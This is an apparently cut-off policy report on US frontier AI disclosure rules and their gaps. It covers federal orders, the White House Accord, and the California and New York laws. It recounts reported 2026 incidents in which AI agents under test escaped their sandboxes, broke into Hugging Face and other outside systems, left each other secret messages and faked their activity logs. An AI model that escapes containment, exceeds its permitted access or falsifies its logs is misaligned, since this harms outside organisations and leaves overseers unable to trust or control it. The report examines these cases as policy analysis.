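# Should national AI safety rules go beyond US reporting requirements, and what would a stronger international regime need?

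## What must frontier AI developers tell US governments today?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The abilities that make these models useful to programmers also let them find unknown flaws in other people's software and work out how to exploit them. Governments worry that abilities useful in biology and chemistry could be misused in similar ways. The company that trained a new model holds most of the evidence about it, so regulation of frontier AI has mostly begun with rules about who must tell the government what, and what the government may do with that information.

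The federal government invites developers to submit models voluntarily before release, but no general federal rule now in force requires them to report their safety tests. Federal export controls do require licences, but they govern who may receive a technology. California imposes binding duties to publish and to report, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Neither state law gives officials the power to approve or refuse a model.

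Any such rule has to distinguish frontier models from other models. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A current data-centre chip performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second, so 50,000 of them running at full speed would take about 23 days to reach that threshold. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows the figure before training starts, but it only loosely predicts a model's abilities. Some laws add a revenue test, and the current federal scheme uses a capability test instead of compute.

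### Five instruments

Discussions of AI policy often conflate reporting, testing and oversight, so it helps to sort the instruments by what each lets the state do.

- Under voluntary disclosure, a developer publishes or hands over what it chooses. Officials can read it, and general laws against deception may apply if it is false, but they cannot demand the page that is missing.
- A reporting requirement lets a public authority demand stated information and punish a developer that stays silent or lies. The authority cannot approve or refuse the model.
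- An audit puts an outsider inside the company to check whether the developer follows its own safety procedures, or the law. The auditor need not test the model at all.
- Compulsory evaluation means that somebody must test the model: what it can do, how it behaves, whether its safeguards hold. What happens after a bad result depends on the rest of the law.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until an authority permits it. Here the state can say no, and a developer that goes ahead anyway breaks the law.

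A law can combine several of these, and small differences in wording decide which it contains. Requiring a company to hand over the results of whatever tests it has run is a reporting requirement, while requiring it to run the tests is compulsory evaluation. This difference was central to the first federal rules for frontier models.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

For a little over a year, US reporting requirements were federal. They came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A president cannot impose new legal duties on private companies by order alone, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government compel firms to answer questions about the country's industrial base. He used it to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the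 order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health and safety.

Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from intruders, who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until there was official guidance on such tests, the order required results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

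Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size could in principle perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so these reports gave the department early notice of who could train a covered model.

The reporting requirements did not oblige companies to run red-team tests. Developers had to report the results of any tests they had run, so a company that did little testing had few results to report. The Commerce Department also could not delay a model's release because of what a developer reported.

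In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule to replace its one-off surveys. The rule would have required US companies to notify the bureau each quarter if they planned to train a covered model or acquire a covered cluster within the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports. The policy archive AGORA now lists the order as defunct in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

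In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It still works through voluntary guidelines and collaboration, according to the law-firm analysis in the National Law Review (2026). Government testers can learn more from this kind of access than from any report, because they can put their own questions to the model. But developers can decline to sign such agreements without breaking any rule.

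### The order of June 2026

Concern about AI models' hacking ability brought the White House back to the subject. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find highly complicated software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On 2 June Trump signed his own order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns defending government networks and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 sets up the following process for frontier models.

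1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consulting other offices, were to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model crosses the threshold, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. A developer can come forward while a model is still under development and ask.
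3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, which may be before the public release. Press accounts tend to blur the two releases. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, describes previews before release to the public. If a developer gave power companies and banks the model a month early, the government's 30 days could start two months before the public launch. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cites.

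Trump's order is weaker than Biden's in that developers "would be able to" take part but don't have to, and they face no penalty under the order if they stay away. It reaches further in that officials can receive access to the model itself and test it, while Biden's officials were entitled only to information about it. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public, so a company could check its plans against it. Trump's order instead uses a classified cyber benchmark, which is closer to the danger that officials care about, but a developer can't be sure whether its model meets the benchmark until somebody with clearance tells it. Because the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, a model with alarming abilities in biology and ordinary ones in hacking would not meet the order's definition.

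The last clause of section 3 says that officials may not read the section as permission to set up mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for new AI models. A National Law Review analysis overstates this as an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing. The clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence. It cannot bind Congress, it does not repeal any power that another statute may contain, and a president can withdraw it unilaterally. It still shows clearly enough that in June 2026 the administration wanted early access without compulsion.

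The order also shifted the lead within the government from NIST, which has traditionally handled federal AI testing and standards, to the Treasury and the security agencies. Section 3 gives NIST only a consultative role.

### What the August framework added

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline. On 4 August, the White House went through it with the leading developers but has not published the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings, so it warrants caution.

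Some of the secrecy is the White House's choice. Trump's order provides for a classified benchmark, and the threshold for covered models is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material did not have to be broadcast to everyone.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework describes a covered frontier model as closed-source, state-of-the-art in capability and a risk to national security, without clearly defining the last two. The closed-source condition is new, since Trump's June order does not distinguish between models that a company keeps on its own servers and open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them once they are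 released. As Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, it therefore misses the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. American developers of open models also complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (snapshots saved partway through training). This makes the test more faithful to what customers will get, but leaves less time to change anything. A mix of administration officials reportedly runs the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days, the model reportedly sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

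Nolan takes that last phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would be unusual, because companies commonly use new models internally well before release, and most governance proposals do not cover that use. The phrase could also refer to government employees. Trump's order requires protections against "insider risk" whenever the government holds a company's model, and limiting those employees' access would fit that requirement. Without the text, it is impossible to tell which reading is correct.

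Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that, a month later, the framework still had no public standard for reporting incidents. It also found that people in the industry still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or which models counted, with one source summing up the definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

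According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, it released the model first to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it was taking part in a voluntary US process for pre-release access, as BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported. This process is presumably the August framework. Outsiders largely depend on such announcements to learn which models the government has seen, and the announcements do not include its findings.

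Both supporters and skeptics of regulation have criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, wants the job given to a civilian agency that people can question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears heavy regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That phrase is legally wrong, since a developer may skip the review and release its model immediately. His worry is more plausible as a prediction about pressure. If officials help choose the trusted partners, and large customers start asking whether a model has been reviewed, a company may have little practical choice but to take part. Published criteria would make that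 pressure easier to judge, so Thierer and the advocates of regulation both have reason to want them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

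The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
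2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problem.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, the monitoring and the detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

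The third layer is an audit as defined above. The outsider checks the company's controls and need not test the model, although the words "or evaluator" allow a company to have the model tested too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method. They agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, so each company can pick its own assessor and settle the scope of the work. The reports go no further than the company's board. None of the four layers sends anything to a government, so the Accord gives the state no information beyond what the August framework already provides.

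The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it follows voluntary commitments Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The signatories said only that it "may make sense" to codify the steps in law as the technology develops.

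The Accord might still matter legally in two ways. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) argues that commitments of this kind can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. A plaintiff could one day point to the four layers as the ordinary standard of care. Crowell & Moring also warn that the regular meetings could create antitrust trouble for the companies, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

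On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, the two terms have the same legal meaning. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. Arnold & Porter point out that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. No proposed text appears to have surfaced by late November. At that time, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term compulsory. A new definition could change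 which products fall under existing laws that use the old one, but it would not by itself require developers to disclose anything.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and others. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027.

### The binding duties: California and New York

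Disclosure requirements for frontier AI developers in the United States currently come from the states, although the White House has tried to halt state regulation of AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

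A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it secures its model weights and how it handles incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played in them. It may use no outside evaluators, as long as the report reflects that.

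Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All developers of frontier models, whatever their size, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

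The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone would often fall outside this definition.

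The Office of Emergency Services can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, and from 2027 it publishes an anonymised annual summary. It cannot delay a release. The state attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes false statements, or does not follow its own published framework. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, their promises about their conduct are legally binding, which gives the act more force than a reporting requirement alone. The maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and it is negligible for the leading developers.

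*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Legislators risked locking in bad policy if they wrote rules too early and leaving people exposed if they waited too long. California chose to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and put public bodies in a position to check their claims. The statute provides more clearly for trust than for verification. It protects employees who report dangers and punishes falsehoods, but it requires no tests or routine inspections. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

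New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The bill legislators passed that June went well beyond disclosure by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban and follows California's design. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires developers to publish a safety framework.

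New York's law is stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. A new office within the Department of Financial Services receives the incident reports, oversees large developers, and publishes annual reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since gone further, adding safety audits to its own law.

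### Who reports what, and to whom

| Rule | Who | What they report or provide | To whom | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security of weights, results of any red-team tests; location and capacity of clusters | Commerce Department | Read and ask questions; no power to block a release |
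| June 2026 order and August framework (voluntary) | Developers of closed models that choose to take part | Access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director designates models | Test the model and help choose trusted partners; no power under the order to require a licence |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Findings of internal teams and outside assessors | Each company's own board committee | See that the company fixes problems; the government receives nothing |
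| SB 53, California: published documents | Large frontier developers (above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue); smaller ones publish a shorter transparency report | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | The public | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for breach of their own framework |
| SB 53, California: reports to the state | Large developers for internal-use summaries; all frontier developers for incidents | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | Share with other public bodies and publish anonymised summaries; no power to block a release |
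| RAISE Act, New York (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, on the same thresholds | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents | Publish annual reports; attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to license a model |

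## Has disclosure been enough so far?

None of the authorities in the table above can block a release, so the rules work only if information changes what somebody does. The record since 2023 is mixed. Outsiders have used published documents to accuse a company, with some evidence, of departing from its own safety plan, and published accounts of security breaches have led to subpoenas and a lawsuit. But officials have learned of serious breaches from the victim, the press or the developer's own announcement. As far as anyone outside government can tell, they have never learned of one from a report required by an AI safety law.

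### The argument over disclosure

Disclosure costs less than most regulation. A developer that already tests its models has most of the material, and the state needs people to read it but not its own laboratories. Disclosure rules can also stay the same when the models change, because they can require a company to publish its current safety procedures without naming a particular test that may be out of date within a year. John Bailey relies on this argument in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), where he calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

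Regulators also know much less than the companies do, and Ziosi and colleagues value California's SB 53 mainly for the evidence it should produce for later laws. Disclosure lets investors price the risks a company admits to, customers choose more careful suppliers, and courts hold developers to what they wrote. Some defenders would not even require disclosure by law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the voluntary commitment between the White House and the leading companies as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

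Critics point out that the developer decides what to measure, as it did under Biden's order. The office that receives a report may have nobody who can interpret it, or no power to act on it. Disclosure can also hurt a company commercially. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

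### How companies kept their earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only where its own public documents showed it had kept the promise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

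The scores use evidence only up to the end of 2024, so they don't reflect what companies have done since. The average was 53%, with OpenAI first at 83% and Apple last at 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

The weakest item was the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, three scored two thirds, and two scored in between. These scores fit the 17% average in the paper's abstract, but not the 22.9% in its results section.

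A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons to say little about how it protects its weights. But the White House created no way to check privately, so nobody can tell whether a company that scored zero was careless or just discreet. High scores also call for caution, because OpenAI documented its practices better than any other signatory, yet its agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026.

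At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies went further than earlier promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By late 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

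*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

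Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on giving internal auditors a role. On the danger that a model escapes human control, their frameworks mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

Those numbers look worse than they are. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and the study scored written commitments, so a company may do more than it has written down, or less. The wording of the commitments matters more than the totals. Stelling and colleagues found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development. SB 53 makes a framework enforceable only as the company wrote it, so a developer that promised to consider a pause can comply by considering one, even if it doesn't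 pause.

### Who knew what in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents got into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests run by the agents' developers. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a long task by taking actions itself, such as running programs.) Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations.

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The agents escaped their closed test environment and, over several days in July, broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had escaped, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney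 General's Office (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates the discovery to 20 July, and the company told the public the next day.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When government and public learned | Duty to report under AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three outside organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | None triggered |
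| OpenAI agents take over a German website | May | OpenAI had noticed irregular agent activity in May | Reuters reported it in September | None triggered |
| Medicare portal | June | By September | September | None under SB 53 unless somebody was hurt or the deception clause applied |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the FBI and, on 16 July, the public; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | None, according to California officials; arguable |

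The Medicare case is one of several. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Meta disclosed a breakout by one of its models a few days after OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases triggered SB 53. There was no general federal duty to report either.

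The California law missed these events because it defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against that definition, which New York and Illinois share. Since nobody was hurt, only the clause on models that deceive their developers could apply, and an incident must meet all three of that clause's conditions.

1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
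2. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so an attack on a real company arguably fell outside it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the act as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.
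3. The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of an inquiry that OpenAI had invited. METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much like deceiving the developer, so the first condition is easier to meet than it seemed in July, though the third is still doubtful. The state announced its view before any independent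 group had published this evidence, which might have changed it.

### Broken pledges and voluntary pauses

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

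A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one ends up with the most advanced model, and the public may be no safer. But a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead gives no protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measured their risks against those of competitors. Anthropic had the best score in that study, which did not cover the new policy.

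The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine leading AI developers twice a year in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED, the latest edition as of July found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change. The act punishes a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework to remove a commitment. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and revise it later, as long as the company follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

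Companies have nonetheless stopped work when nobody ordered them to.

- In July OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- In August it halted some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had concluded that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.
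- Later that month OpenAI said it would slow the pace of development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Axios reported that this included a two-week pause in part of its training.
- Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
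- In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed government sites, the Associated Press reported.

These pauses show that developers sometimes stop work without being forced to, even when stopping sets them back in a race. The August halt to work on Astra is the most encouraging, because OpenAI acted on a finding about what the model could do, which is how a safety framework is meant to work. Most of the others came after something had gone wrong. In each case the company decided what to stop and when it was safe to start again, and outsiders could not independently check whether the repairs had worked.

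### SB 53's first year

Nobody outside the state government can say how many incident reports developers have filed under SB 53. The act exempts the reports from California's public records law, as the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack shows. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Confidentiality is justified because an incident report may describe a flaw that others could exploit, but it leaves even legislators uncertain. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

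The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for such a model, including protection against it deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

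OpenAI denied any breach. According to Nolan, the company said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement.

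This episode supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. A small watchdog group spotted a possible violation within days, using documents that OpenAI had to publish, and the state spent nothing. But the dispute depends on what the model could do, and OpenAI itself ran the tests, chose the substitutes and interpreted its own ambiguous rule. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under the act appears to have followed by late November.

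The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over a breach of the act, though employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for raising concerns. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the attorney general's office. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services has also been hiring, and someone who helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53 now works there.

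The Hugging Face breach produced much more enforcement than SB 53 has. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His office accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of violating a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

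In defence of disclosure, the lawsuit came less than four months after OpenAI identified its models as the attackers, and investigators had detailed public accounts to work from. But those accounts came from the victim and from a developer that chose to speak. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker defences and their developer had kept quiet, the attorneys general might have had nothing to investigate.

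OpenAI now thinks the act is too weak, although it opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the breach, it asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could compromise another organisation's confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November, California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

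### What more reporting could fix

A better reporting requirement would solve some of these problems with little extra burden. The most obvious fix is to broaden the definition of an incident. If developers had to report any escape from a test environment or any entry into another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt, all the intrusions in the table would have qualified once the developer knew of them.

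A wider definition might also have produced an early warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular agent activity in May. If that activity had met the wider definition, OpenAI would have had to report it to state officials within 15 days. They would have had the report by mid-June at the latest, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The reports could also include more detail, since the state laws require little beyond the date of an incident and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face incident, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it should have recognized the risk from earlier events. They want agencies to have the power to revise the reporting rules as they learn more, and want the rules to cover unreleased models, which are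 often more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. Requiring every developer to report would also remove much of the advantage of staying silent. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and nobody could tell whether the others had better security or had not disclosed their failures.

Even under stricter reporting rules, a company can avoid reporting bad news by looking less hard for it, if the rules cover only what its risk assessments find and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements alongside the reports.

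Even a very strict reporting duty would not prevent other failures. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after working it out, so a 24-hour deadline would have made almost no difference. The company had failed to notice what its agents were doing, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have made it notice sooner. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposes, would address this more directly, but somebody has to check that the monitoring works. The 15 attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An inspector could have found such faults before July.

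The power to inspect also determines which questions investigators can answer after an incident. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen warning signs in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. An official with a legal right of entry would not have had to accept those terms. Officials can subpoena the same records, but in this case they did so only after the damage had occurred.

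Reporting also cannot stop dangerous work that is already under way. In their August letter, the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop its tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They threatened action, but the letter could not force the company to comply. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack. Without such a law, officials who want to halt a test have to persuade the developer or go to court, where they must prove that the test is dangerous even though the developer holds the records.

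## Should independent evaluation be compulsory?

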